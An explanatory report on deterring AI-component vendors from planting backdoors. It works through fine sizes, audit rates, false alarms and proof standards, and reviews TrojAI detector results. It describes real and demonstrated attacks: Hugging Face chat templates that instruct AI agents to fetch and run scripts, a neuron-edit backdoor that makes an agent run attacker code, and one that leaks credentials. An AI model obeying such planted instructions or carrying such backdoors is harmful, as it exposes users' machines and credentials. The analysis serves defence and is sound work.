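# Fines and audit rates for deterring vendors who plant backdoors in AI models and datasets

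## Buying AI components that may contain a backdoor

Organisations that build AI systems usually download or buy some of the components, including pretrained models, add-ons that adapt a model to a particular job, and datasets for further training. A vendor can hide a backdoor in any of these. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model, directly or through its training data, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Tests miss some backdoors, but a buyer can still discourage vendors from planting them by testing a share of what they deliver and fining a vendor when a backdoor is discovered. This raises the questions of how large the fine must be, how often the buyer must test, and whether the threat still works with many vendors. Economists and game theorists have studied similar questions in other settings for decades.

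### What buyers acquire

*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes how developers usually acquire a model. They pick a pretrained one from a public repository such as Hugging Face, import it with a few lines of code, check that its inputs and outputs fit the existing system, often train it further on the organisation's own data, and put it into service. They get add-ons the same way. A typical add-on is the LoRA adapter, a small file of extra weights (the numbers a model learns in training) that changes how a larger model behaves without replacing it. *FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026), a design for a market in such material, lists adapters among the goods on offer, alongside text collections, prompt templates, human preference labels and safety test cases. "Vendor" here means anyone who supplies such things, including the owner of an anonymous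 account who gives models away.

Buyers cannot protect themselves just by reading the training data. Modern datasets can contain a billion data points, too many to clean or monitor, according to the software documentation of TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors. Training the model further does not reliably remove a backdoor either.

### How a backdoor escapes ordinary tests

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran that programme. The summary in IARPA's *TrojAI* describes a classifier that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, with a backdoor that makes it label anyone with a military patch a civilian. In the documentation's example, a model classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign when someone sticks a post-it note on it. Attackers can plant a backdoor by adding mislabelled examples to the training data, by adding correctly labelled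 but specially crafted ones, or by editing the model's weights.

An accuracy test compares a model's answers with known correct answers on a sample of ordinary inputs. A well-chosen trigger is rare in ordinary inputs, so the sample almost never contains it. Suppose a trigger appears by chance in one input out of a million and the buyer measures accuracy on 10,000 inputs. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 1 per cent, and if one did, the measured accuracy would change by a hundredth of a percentage point.

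A buyer who compares models by their scores on harmless tasks may choose a backdoored one. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools), the backdoored models did better on such tasks than baseline models without task-specific training.

Safety evaluations can also miss backdoors. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes a backdoor called Lazarus, which the researchers planted by altering fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no retraining. The agent behaved normally in standard safety evaluations. In one example, a change of date triggered the backdoor, and the agent downloaded and ran the attacker's code. AI agents that the researchers asked to audit the weights could spot the edits, but they needed the original weights for comparison to do so reliably.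 Such a comparison suits a buyer who fears that someone tampered with the model before it was delivered. If the vendor trained the model and planted the backdoor itself, there may be no clean original to compare.

### Tampered components on public repositories

Press reports use "malicious model" for two different things. One is a model file containing malicious code, an ordinary program that attacks the machine that opens or runs the file. The other is a model with a backdoor in its weights, where the learned numbers themselves produce the harmful output without a separate program. Most publicly reported real attacks have used malicious code.

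In the best-described recent case, from November 2026, the security firm Malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total (ThreatRoundup, *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). In two of them, the uploader had attached a Windows program to the end of the model file, which the software for running models never reads. The uploader then changed the chat template, a short script that frames every prompt, so that the model opened each reply with a command. If a user pasted that command into a terminal, it unpacked and started the program, which stole browser passwords, targeted cryptocurrency wallets and mined cryptocurrency when the machine was idle. The other three models had a template that was triggered by the words "What is" and instructed any AI agent with terminal access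 to download and run a script.

Those three come close to a backdoor because they have a trigger, but the trigger was in readable text. Malspark's free scanner can find such text without running the model and rebuild a clean file with identical weights. The scan covered only templates and trailing data, so its result of five in 3.27 million can't be used to estimate how many models have backdoors in their weights. The templates were clean when the models were first uploaded on 22 November, and the uploader made them malicious four days later, so a buyer who checked only the first version's template would have found nothing wrong. Hugging Face had removed all five by 29 November, after 2,807 downloads, according to 黃's report for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*.

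In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release almost word for word and shipped a loading script that fetched password-stealing software (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026). It showed over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face took it down. In the same month, Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (2026) described a malicious add-on, a LoRA file that ran commands and read sensitive files as soon as a user loaded it. The Next Web (2026) reports that the firm Protect AI had scanned more than four million models and flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, though nobody has shown that each one was an attack.

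The reports from autumn 2026 on backdoors in the weights describe demonstrations by researchers. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the firm ProjectDiscovery hid one in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, using a public dataset and a rented processor. When a coding tool ran the model, it gave away project credentials once the trigger appeared. Microsoft had seen no attacker use Lazarus. The lack of known attacks is only weak reassurance, because a successful backdoor goes unnoticed. IARPA describes most such attacks as "currently undetectable or unknown".

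### Three kinds of vendor

A buyer who finds a backdoor learns little from the component about why it is there. TrojAI warns of vendors and repositories that are "malicious, compromised or incompetent". For deterrence, it helps to distinguish vendors by their decisions and goals.

A profit-seeking vendor plants a backdoor because it expects to earn more that way, for instance by stealing credentials or selling access. The uploaders in the Malspark case appear to be this type, judging by the wallets and the mining. This vendor weighs financial gains against financial losses, so a large enough expected loss should deter it.

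A state-directed vendor plants backdoors on a government's orders. Its reward may be intelligence or sabotage, which has no market price, and refusing may hurt it more than any fine a buyer could impose. There is little public evidence about such vendors. The closest recent reporting is from Help Net Security, which quoted F5 Labs researchers as saying that Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) might include specific fine-tuning "for reasons that may be opaque". The researchers were raising a concern about what buyers cannot check, and F5 Labs documents no planted backdoor there.

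An unknowing vendor passes on a backdoor that someone else planted. It may have built on a poisoned dataset or repackaged a tampered model, or an intruder may have altered its stored files. In joint guidance covered in the same article, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that others may modify and redistribute an open-weight model before an organization obtains it, and they recommend using cryptographic signatures to confirm that the file received matches the one originally published. A signature reveals tampering after publication, but it doesn't protect against a publisher who planted the backdoor or unknowingly signed a model that had one. Because an unknowing vendor doesn't choose to plant the backdoor, a fine can influence only how carefully it checks its suppliers.

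### Terms and a running example

The sensitivity of a backdoor test is the probability that it flags a component that has a backdoor. At a sensitivity of 0.6, a buyer who tests 100 backdoored components can expect to catch about 60 and put the other 40 into service. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test flags a clean component. At a rate of 0.05, a buyer who tests 1,000 clean components can expect to wrongly flag about 50.

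The table sets out one example with fixed, invented numbers, so results computed from them are not findings about real markets.

| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | b | What the vendor earns from a backdoor that it delivers undetected | €1 million |
| Fine | F | What the vendor loses when the buyer proves a backdoor against it, beyond losing the gain | €4 million |
| Damage | D | The buyer's loss from an undetected backdoor | €10 million |
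| Test cost | c | The buyer's cost of testing one component | €20,000 |
| Sensitivity | s | Probability that a test flags a backdoored component | 0.6 |
| False alarm rate | f | Probability that a test flags a clean component | 0 |
| Audit rate | a | Share of delivered components that the buyer tests | The buyer's choice |
| Detection probability | p | a × s | At most 0.6 |

In this example, one undetected backdoor costs as much as 500 tests. The example also assumes that a flag always leads to proof and to the fine, which favors the buyer.

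Expected value is the average result of a gamble, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Suppose a vendor plants a backdoor in a component that the buyer is certain to test. The test has a 0.4 probability of missing the backdoor, in which case the vendor gains €1 million. Otherwise, the test flags it and the vendor pays €4 million. The expected value in millions of euros is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 4 = −2, an average loss of €2 million compared with delivering a clean component, which counts as zero.

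The buyer and vendor are in an inspection game, in which one side chooses whether to violate, the other chooses whether to inspect, and each anticipates the other's choice. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If the buyer always tests and the vendor never plants a backdoor, they are not in equilibrium, because the buyer would save €20,000 per component by not testing. If the buyer never tests and the vendor always plants one, they are not in equilibrium either, because the buyer would gain by starting to test.

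That leaves a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses among its actions at random with set probabilities. *Hardware Trojan Detection Game* (Saad, Sanjab and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons for modelling attackers and testers this way. Randomising keeps the opponent from guessing a player's move, and in repeated dealings the probabilities represent how often the player takes each action. With an audit rate of 0.3, for example, a vendor can't be sure whether a particular component will be audited, and about 30% of components are audited over time.

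Commitment is the buyer's ability to fix an audit rate in advance and keep to it when vendors appear honest. It lets the buyer hold to a rate that makes honesty the vendor's best choice, whereas a buyer who cannot commit is tempted to stop testing as soon as vendors behave. Models differ on whether the inspecting side can commit. In *Audit Games* (2013), an auditor who can check only one of many targets commits to a probability of checking each, and the violator then picks its best response. In *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026), which concerns audits of whether AI operators have removed data from trained models, the auditor cannot commit because each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

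### Where the question comes from

Since the 1960s, economists who study crime have modelled offenders as weighing the gain from an offence against the expected punishment, so a heavier penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. In the same decade, arms control analysts studied how an inspector with a limited number of visits should use them against a state that might be cheating on a treaty, and their work led to the theory of inspection games. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses both traditions to choose training rewards for one AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it.

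A similar problem arose earlier with computer chips. Firms and government agencies that send their designs to outside factories worry that a manufacturer will insert a hidden malicious circuit, which the chip literature calls a Trojan, and they lack the resources to test for every type. Saad and colleagues included a fine in their model of the contest between manufacturer and buyer, and defined it broadly to cover monetary penalties, the end of the contract and damage to the manufacturer's reputation. The fine in the table above is defined just as broadly.

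No published study appears to work out how large the fine should be for a vendor who sells a backdoored AI model or dataset, but several recent ones address part of the problem. *Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who may deliver a worse model than the buyer ordered and a buyer whose check is costly and imperfect. The seller cheats less often when the check is more accurate and more often when it is more expensive. But the seller's payoff is the payment minus the cost of the model, so a seller who is caught loses the sale and pays no fine.

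Other papers model penalties for offences other than planting backdoors. *Governing AI Forgetting* models fines for failing to remove data. In *OVIG* (2026), a firm that trains a model for a client forfeits a deposit if an audit rejects its work. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models a vendor, a customer and a regulator who imposes penalties based on evidence of harm. The vendor chooses how much to spend on preventing harm and how open to be to audits.

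Tran-Truong and colleagues probably come closest to this problem, since poisoned adapters are among the manipulations they want to deter. They aim to use hidden audits and deductions for risk to keep the expected profit from common manipulations no higher than that from honest participation. But they study a market whose operator scores contributions to a shared system before paying for them. A buyer under an ordinary supply contract may have paid long before a backdoor is discovered, and then has to recover the money from the vendor.

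## How large the fine must be

### The deterrence condition

The expected value worked out earlier was for a component that the buyer was certain to test. At any detection probability p, planting a backdoor is worth on average

(1 − p)b − pF.

A vendor that cares only about average profit has no reason to plant a backdoor when this expression is zero or negative. Rearranging it gives the deterrence condition:

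F ≥ b(1 − p)/p, or equally p ≥ b/(b + F).

This assumes that a vendor who is caught loses the gain b, which is right when a test before installation leads the buyer to reject the component. If the backdoor is discovered too late, for instance after the vendor has sold the stolen credentials, the vendor keeps b even when caught. Planting is then worth b − pF, where p is the probability of detection and F is the fine, so the fine must be at least b/p. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of law enforcement, uses this version, in which a person commits an offence if the gain exceeds the probability of detection times the fine.

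If the buyer in the running example tests half of all components, p = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The smallest fine that deters the vendor is then €2.33 million if the vendor loses the gain and €3.33 million if the vendor keeps it. The second fine is always larger by b because it must also cancel out the gain. The table gives the smallest fine at other audit rates.

| Audit rate | Detection probability | Smallest fine, gain lost | Smallest fine, gain kept |
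|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 | €0.67 million | €1.67 million |
| 50% | 0.3 | €2.33 million | €3.33 million |
| 25% | 0.15 | €5.67 million | €6.67 million |
| 10% | 0.06 | €15.67 million | €16.67 million |
| 1% | 0.006 | €165.67 million | €166.67 million |

In practice a statute may cap the fine, or the vendor may be too poor to pay it. If the fine is limited to F, a test with a sensitivity s below b/(b + F) cannot deter the vendor however often the buyer uses it, because p can never exceed s. With a fine of €4 million the threshold is 0.2. If the test had a sensitivity of 0.15, the vendor would still make an average of €250,000 from each backdoor even if the buyer tested every component. The vendor would therefore go on planting backdoors, although the tests would keep 15 per cent of them out of service.

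A large enough gain, like a poor test, can make planting a backdoor profitable even if the buyer tests everything. At the example's sensitivity of 0.6 and fine of €4 million, this happens when the vendor's gain exceeds €6 million. Only the vendor knows its gain, so the buyer has to set a fine high enough to deter a vendor with the largest gain the buyer thinks plausible.

### High fines and few audits

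A buyer can save money on audits and still meet the deterrence condition by setting a larger fine. Becker (1974) made the general argument in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. Catching offenders takes the time of police, judges and juries, whereas a fine only moves money from one party to another. If the authorities lower the probability of conviction and raise the punishment enough to keep the expected punishment the same, offenders who care only about averages behave as before, and catching them costs less. The authorities can repeat this until the probability is close to zero and the punishment is very large. Polinsky and Shavell add that the offender's wealth limits the fine. In their basic model, the best fine takes everything the offender has, because the authorities could always raise a smaller fine and save on detection.

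In the running example, a fine of €4 million requires p = 0.2, so the buyer must test a third of its components, at an average cost of €6,667 per component delivered. With a fine of €19 million, the buyer can test one in twelve, which reduces the average cost to €1,667. With a fine of €99 million, it can test one in sixty, at an average cost of €333. Raising the fine from €4 million to €19 million therefore saves €5,000 per component, while adding another €80 million saves only €1,333, a small benefit given the difficulties that very large fines bring.

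Real enforcement often combines rare audits with small fines. Polinsky and Shavell report that US authorities audited 1.7 per cent of individual tax returns in 1995 and usually charged a penalty of 20 per cent of the underpayment. The deterrence condition would require a penalty of about 58 times the underpayment at that audit rate, even if every audit found the offence.

In their model, it is also best to tolerate some offences. When the expected fine is just below the harm, the extra offenders gain almost as much as others lose, so society loses little and saves on enforcement. This reasoning depends on counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, an essay from 1970, doubted that society values what a murderer or an arsonist gets from the crime. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving such gains out would favour stronger and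 possibly complete deterrence. Stigler's doubt applies to a buyer of AI components, which has no reason to value what a vendor earns by stealing its credentials. In the running example, the vendor's gain is also only a tenth of the damage.

### Graded fines

Stigler objected to punishing every crime with the maximum penalty because the penalties then give offenders no reason to choose a lesser crime. If a thief loses a hand for taking five dollars, he wrote, the thief may as well take $5,000. He used the term marginal deterrence for the extra discouragement that a harsher penalty attaches to the larger crime.

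A vendor has a similar choice between more and less harmful backdoors. Suppose the buyer tests a quarter of its components, which gives a probability p = 0.15 of catching a backdoor, and can't impose a fine above €4 million. A backdoor that steals credentials brings the usual €1 million if it isn't caught, so even with the maximum fine it earns the vendor €250,000 on average. A milder backdoor, such as one that steers users towards a particular product, brings €400,000 if it isn't caught. If it also carries the maximum fine, it loses the vendor €260,000 on average, so the vendor chooses to steal credentials. If the buyer lowers the fine for the milder backdoor to €500,000, that backdoor earns €265,000 on average and the vendor chooses it instead.

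The maximum fine deterred vendors who could plant only the milder backdoor, but this leniency now gives them a reason to plant it. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same conflict between steering offenders towards smaller harms and deterring offences in general. In their model with two possible offences, the best policy keeps the maximum fine for the more harmful offence and sets the expected fine for the other below the harm that offence causes.

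*A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* shows that grading fines helps when one level of enforcement effort sets the same probability of detection for every act. If the authorities can direct effort at each act separately, the best sanction is the same for all of them. A buyer who runs one general test on each component is closer to the case where grading helps, although the test may well be better at finding some kinds of backdoor than others. Grading is worthwhile only when the maximum fine fails to deter the worst backdoor. In the running example, a buyer who tests half its components can apply the €4 million fine to both kinds of backdoor, and neither is then profitable.

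### Risk, and certainty against severity

So far we have assumed that the vendor cares only about its average payoff. A risk-averse vendor dislikes a gamble even when the average payoff is zero, so a smaller fine deters it. Suppose a vendor has €5 million and its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its wealth, a common assumption under which every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. At p = 0.3, a fine of €1.73 million would deter this vendor, compared with €2.33 million for a vendor indifferent to risk.

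Risk aversion makes a rare, heavy fine an even stronger deterrent, yet Polinsky and Shavell conclude that it is generally a reason to set the fine below the maximum. They count the large risk that a heavy fine places on people as a social cost. A buyer may not mind placing that risk on guilty vendors, but if tests sometimes flag clean components, honest vendors bear it too and will want a higher price in return.

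Some offenders may instead like risk. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the probability of punishment affects crime more than changing its severity. In his model, this can be true only if offenders prefer risk, at least over the relevant range of punishments. He cited two studies from the 1960s, by Smigel and by Ehrlich, that used US state data on seven serious crimes. Higher conviction rates and longer sentences were both associated with fewer offences, and the conviction rate usually had the larger effect. These are correlations, and a state with a lot of crime may convict a smaller share of offenders because its police are overstretched, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of the conviction rate.

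It is doubtful how far this applies to firms that pay fines. The crimes in those studies led mainly to prison, and Polinsky and Shavell argue that lengthening a sentence may add less and less deterrence, because much of the stigma comes with the first spell in prison and people give less weight to years far in the future. Neither reason applies to a fine that a vendor must pay at once, since €4 million costs twice as much as €2 million as long as the vendor can pay it. Polinsky and Shavell recommend more severity for firms. They observe that fines for corporate safety violations are often tiny beside corporate assets, and they cite an estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged 33 per cent of the harm done, excluding restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. They derive their recommendation for firms from theory and do not measure how firms respond to higher fines.

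Two other reasons to favour certainty do apply to vendors. The first is that a vendor responds to the audit rate it thinks it faces. Polinsky and Shavell point out that if people take a year to notice a rise in the probability of detection from 10 to 15 per cent, there may be little extra deterrence in that year. A vendor whose components the buyer tests regularly learns the rate from experience. With an audit rate of one in sixty, a vendor may go years without being audited and could reasonably conclude that the buyer has stopped auditing.

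Raising the fine on a vendor may do little more to restrain an employee who would plant a backdoor. The fine gives the vendor a reason to supervise its staff, but the vendor can only dock pay or dismiss people, and an employee who stands to gain a lot may accept that risk. Polinsky and Shavell suggest personal criminal liability for such cases, but a buyer can't impose it.

### Vendors who pass on someone else's backdoor

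All the fines above are based on the vendor's gain. Friedman (1981) distinguishes two criteria for setting a punishment, the benefit to the offender and the damage to the victim. Benefit is the natural criterion for deliberate backdoors, because the aim is to make planting them unprofitable. If the vendor didn't know about the backdoor, a fine can only encourage care in checking suppliers, and the right amount of care depends on the damage.

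Suppose a vendor builds on outside datasets, and 2 per cent of its components end up with a backdoor that someone else planted. A check costing €50,000 per component would halve that share. The buyer still finds backdoors with p = 0.3, but only after they have done their damage. The check prevents one backdoor in every hundred components, which saves the buyer an average of €100,000 per component, more than the check costs. But under the gain-based fine of €3.33 million, it saves the vendor only 0.01 × 0.3 × €3.33 million, or €10,000, per component, so the vendor will skip it.

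The remedy in Polinsky and Shavell is a fine equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, a rule that goes back to Bentham. Here that is D/p, or €33.3 million. The vendor's expected fine for each backdoor it passes on is then €10 million, the same as the damage, and the check saves the vendor the full €100,000. The vendor therefore has a reason to make all the checks that cost less than the damage they prevent, and no others. If the buyer's tests catch backdoors before use, the detected ones do no damage, and the required fine falls to D(1 − p)/p, or €23.3 million.

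A harm-based fine would also deter deliberate planting in this example, since the damage is ten times the gain. But a vendor that sells model add-ons is unlikely to have the €33 million to pay it. Hylton and Miceli (2004) find that simply dividing the harm by the probability of punishment does not work for damages in civil courts, because the size of the award affects how many people sue. A buyer who can collect €33 million for €10 million of damage has a strong reason to look for more claims, which changes the probability that the fine was meant to correct for.

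A buyer can get similar care with a smaller fine by specifying in the contract which precautions the vendor must take. Under strict liability, the vendor pays for every backdoor the buyer finds, whereas under fault-based liability it pays only if it also neglected an agreed precaution. If the contract requires the €50,000 check, a vendor that does the check pays no fine, while one that skips it faces an expected fine of 0.02 × 0.3 × F. A fine of €8.33 million is therefore enough to make the check worthwhile.

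The buyer could also fine the vendor for neglect, whether or not a backdoor turns up. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate this with a substandard chemical tank that has a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 million of harm. If owners are sure to be fined $1 million for using the tank, they are deterred as well as by a fine of $10 million after a spill, and more of them can afford the smaller fine. In the running example, skipping the check adds €100,000 of expected damage. A buyer who inspects the vendor's records for half of its deliveries could set the fine at €200,000.

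Both approaches work only if the buyer knows which precautions are worth taking and can verify them. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory that can reduce its pollution by installing a scrubber and cleaning it well. An inspector can confirm that the scrubber exists but may not know how well the firm maintains it, so a rule based on fault gives the firm too little incentive to clean it. Similarly, a vendor whose contract requires it to scan its datasets may still ignore the warnings.

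Heavy liability for honest mistakes can also discourage vendors from looking for backdoors. A vendor that discovers one in something it has already delivered may prefer silence to a fine of €33 million. Polinsky and Shavell propose a lower fine for those who report themselves. If the usual fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the expected fine is $100, so a $99 fine for self-reporters makes reporting worthwhile and barely weakens deterrence. The equivalent for the vendor here is just under €10 million, which is still a lot to pay after reporting voluntarily. A report that arrives before anyone uses the trigger may prevent most of the damage, which would justify a much larger discount.

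### False alarms

The fines so far assume that a test never flags a clean component. If it does so at a rate f, an honest vendor also expects to pay something: the buyer tests its component with probability a, the test wrongly flags it with probability f, and the expected fine is afF. Planting a backdoor now has to be no better than this loss:

(1 − as)b − asF ≤ −afF,

which gives

F ≥ b(1 − as)/(a(s − f)).

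With a false alarm rate of 0.05 and half of all components tested, the smallest fine in the running example rises from €2.33 million to €2.55 million. An honest vendor would pay an average of about €64,000 in fines per component. The required fine grows without limit as the false alarm rate f approaches the detection rate s. If the two rates are equal, the test flags clean and backdoored components equally often and gives vendors no reason to be honest.

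False alarms weaken deterrence because a vendor that may be fined even when honest has less to lose by planting a backdoor. If the vendor keeps its gain when caught, the required fine is b/(a(s − f)), where b is the gain, a is the audit rate, s is the share of backdoors that audits detect, and f is the share of clean components they wrongly flag. One extra false alarm per hundred clean components therefore weakens deterrence as much as one extra miss per hundred backdoors. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit this equivalence to a 1986 article by Png. If the vendor loses its gain when caught, a miss is slightly worse than a false alarm because it also lets the vendor keep the gain.

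The equivalence holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. Rizzolli and Stanca show that for risk-averse people, punishing the innocent damages deterrence more than acquitting the guilty, because a fine hurts an innocent person more than an offender who has the proceeds of the crime. They tested this in two laboratory experiments in which participants chose whether to steal from others at various error rates. Both kinds of error increased theft, and punishing the innocent increased it more. The difference vanished when the expected utility of stealing was held constant, which suggests that risk aversion explains it and that a special dislike of unjust punishment adds little. Small vendors, at least, may be similarly averse to a ruinous loss, though the experiments did not test firms.

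False alarms also affect the choice between frequent audits and heavy fines. If the buyer tests half of all components, an honest vendor has a 2.5 per cent chance per component of wrongly paying a €2.55 million fine. If the buyer tests one in ten, that chance falls to 0.5 per cent, but the required fine rises to €17.1 million. The buyer saves €8,000 per component on testing, while the honest vendor's expected payment rises from €64,000 to €85,000 and its possible loss is nearly seven times as large.

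Honest vendors will add these expected fines to their prices. If the fine is paid to the buyer, the buyer gets the money back on average, and the only real cost comes from the vendor's dislike of risk. But the fine as defined here also includes lost contracts and damaged reputation. Vendors will charge for those risks too, and the buyer receives nothing when they happen. Some honest vendors may instead leave the market, which gives the buyer fewer honest vendors to choose from. Stigler argued that the cost of enforcement should in principle include reimbursing people who are charged and then acquitted. A buyer could similarly promise to pay a vendor's costs whenever a flag proves false, which would make honesty more attractive again.

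Blaming a vendor for a real backdoor that someone else planted is a different kind of error. Rizzolli and Stanca report an argument by Lando that convicting the wrong person for a crime that did happen need not weaken deterrence. A person can be wrongly convicted this way whether or not he commits a crime himself, so the risk lowers the value of honesty and dishonesty alike. By the same reasoning, the risk of being blamed for a supplier's backdoor doesn't make a vendor more willing to plant one, though it still raises the price that honest vendors charge.

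### Proof before punishment

When backdoors are rare, most flags are wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tested components, or 1 per cent, have a backdoor. The test flags 60 of them, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean components, so only 11 per cent of the flags are right. If deterrence works and the share of backdoored components falls to 0.1 per cent, about 1 per cent of the flags are right, and if vendors stop planting backdoors altogether, every flag is wrong.

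When backdoors are rare, nine out of ten flags may be false. This doesn't affect deterrence in the model, because the condition for deterring a vendor doesn't include the share of components that are backdoored. A vendor compares its chance of being flagged if it plants a backdoor with its chance if it doesn't. But few vendors would sign a contract that fined them on such unreliable evidence, and a court would be unlikely to enforce it.

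The obvious solution is to investigate flagged components before fining anyone. Suppose the buyer rejects every flagged component but fines the vendor only if an investigation confirms a backdoor. Among flagged components, the investigation confirms 80 per cent of the real backdoors and wrongly finds one in 2 per cent of the clean components. The smallest fine that deters vendors is then €2.92 million, only 15 per cent more than without the investigation. An honest vendor's expected fine drops from €64,000 to about €1,500 per component, although it still loses the sale when a flag is false. If 1 per cent of components are backdoored, 83 per cent of the vendors fined are guilty.

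Requiring more proof raises the necessary fine only a little here because the investigation distinguishes the two cases well. If it confirmed only 20 per cent of real backdoors, the fine would have to be €11.8 million. Rizzolli and Stanca note that, in general, requiring more evidence convicts fewer innocent people and acquits more guilty ones, whereas better forensic methods reduce both errors.

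Courts differ in how much proof they require. In civil cases, common-law countries such as England usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that this standard, combined with the common-law rules of evidence, may give people the strongest incentives to behave well, even though it does not minimise mistakes. It attributes the higher standard in civil-law countries such as France to a greater concern to avoid error. Rizzolli and Saraceno (2013) collect other explanations for high standards, including the moral harm of judicial mistakes and the excessive precautions people tend to take when they fear a wrongful judgment.

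The "more likely than not" standard is harder to meet when backdoors are rare. A flagged component has an 11 per cent chance of having a backdoor, which rises to 83 per cent, enough to meet the standard, if the flag is confirmed. But if only one component in a thousand has a backdoor, even a confirmed flag is right only about a third of the time. A judge who took that rarity into account would reject the claim, and a vendor who foresaw this would have little to fear from planting a backdoor. Deterrence that made backdoors this rare would therefore weaken itself, unless investigations became accurate enough to convince a judge who starts out believing that almost every vendor is honest.

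The size of the fine can also affect whether a court imposes it. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if punishments are very high. *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) models this problem. When a court must be sure beyond reasonable doubt, a heavier penalty lowers the probability of conviction, so maximal penalties for every offence may encourage crime. If a claim for €4 million succeeds in 80 per cent of cases and a claim for €12 million in 20 per cent, tripling the fine lowers the expected penalty after detection from €3.2 million to €2.4 million. Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the seriousness of the offence.

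Settlements reduce the fine in a similar way. A vendor with an even chance of losing a €4 million claim will settle for about €2 million, plus or minus legal costs. If the buyer can prove its case for only half the backdoors it finds, the fine needed in the running example doubles from €2.33 million to €4.67 million, which is more than the €4 million available. The buyer would then have to test more components or gather better evidence. It could also rely more on penalties that don't require a court, such as ending the contract.

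## How well tests find planted backdoors

The fines above depend on the assumption that a test catches 60 per cent of backdoors and flags few or no clean components. The largest public body of evidence on real error rates comes from TrojAI, IARPA's programme on backdoor detection. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how research teams built detectors and how well those detectors worked.

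### How TrojAI tested its detectors

A test team led by NIST, the US standards agency, produced 19,264 models, about half with a backdoor. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters. The team trained many from scratch but made the language models by training public ones further. Reese and colleagues describe the entry rules for two language rounds. In both, a backdoored model qualified only if it did well on ordinary inputs and its trigger worked reliably.

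The testers released some models, labelled clean or backdoored, so the teams could develop their detectors. They kept the rest on a closed server, where the submitted detectors ran without internet access and nobody could examine the models by hand. The detectors had to work from finished models, without information about how the makers had trained them, as many buyers must.

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It needs known clean and backdoored models to learn from, but screening another model then takes little computing. In one malware round, a weight-analysis detector screened all the models in about ten minutes. Trigger reconstruction searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave, which takes far more computing. Some existing scanners needed an average of 50 hours for a single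 object-detection model, until one team cut this to a few hundred seconds. Reese and colleagues call reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew.

Reconstruction also suits a buyer who must prove a backdoor before collecting a fine, because it yields a trigger that anyone can test, whereas weight analysis yields only a probability. The final report suggests screening models by their weights and then verifying the suspicious ones by reconstruction, much like the investigation of flagged components described earlier.

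### From detector scores to fines

Most published results give the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. But a buyer needs a cut-off above which it flags a component, and the AUC alone doesn't determine how many backdoors a given cut-off catches.

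The AUCs in the table are TrojAI results for trigger reconstruction. The other two columns are rough estimates calculated from them, using the running example with half of all components tested. The calculations assume that the suspicion scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the buyer sets the cut-off to flag 5 per cent of clean models.

| Kind of model | AUC | Sensitivity at 5% false alarms | Smallest fine |
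|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware classifiers | 0.99 | 0.95 | €1.17 million |
| Object detection, 2023 | 0.93 | 0.67 | €2.14 million |
| Named-entity recognition in text | 0.92 | 0.63 | €2.34 million |
| Image classification, 2022 | 0.86 | 0.45 | €3.83 million |
| Network traffic classifiers | 0.71 | 0.19 | €12.5 million |

The example's sensitivity of 0.6 is close to the results for object detection and named-entity recognition. For the network traffic models, a €4 million fine would not deter a vendor even if the buyer tested every component, because the fine would have to be at least €5.6 million. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and if some backdoored models look entirely clean to a detector, its sensitivity at a strict cut-off could be well below the figure in the table.

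The better approach also depends on the kind of model. Weight analysis reached 0.99 on the 2022 image classifiers, but only 0.75 on the 2023 object-detection models.

One detector's published scores are enough to work out its error rates. In a competition round on small classifiers that look for malware in PDF files, it gave every model a backdoor probability of either 0 or 0.92. Its AUC was 0.958, and its cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, was only 0.147. Giving even one backdoored model a probability of 0 would have made the cross-entropy enormous, so the detector must have flagged every backdoored model. The AUC then implies that it also flagged about 8.3 per cent of the clean ones.

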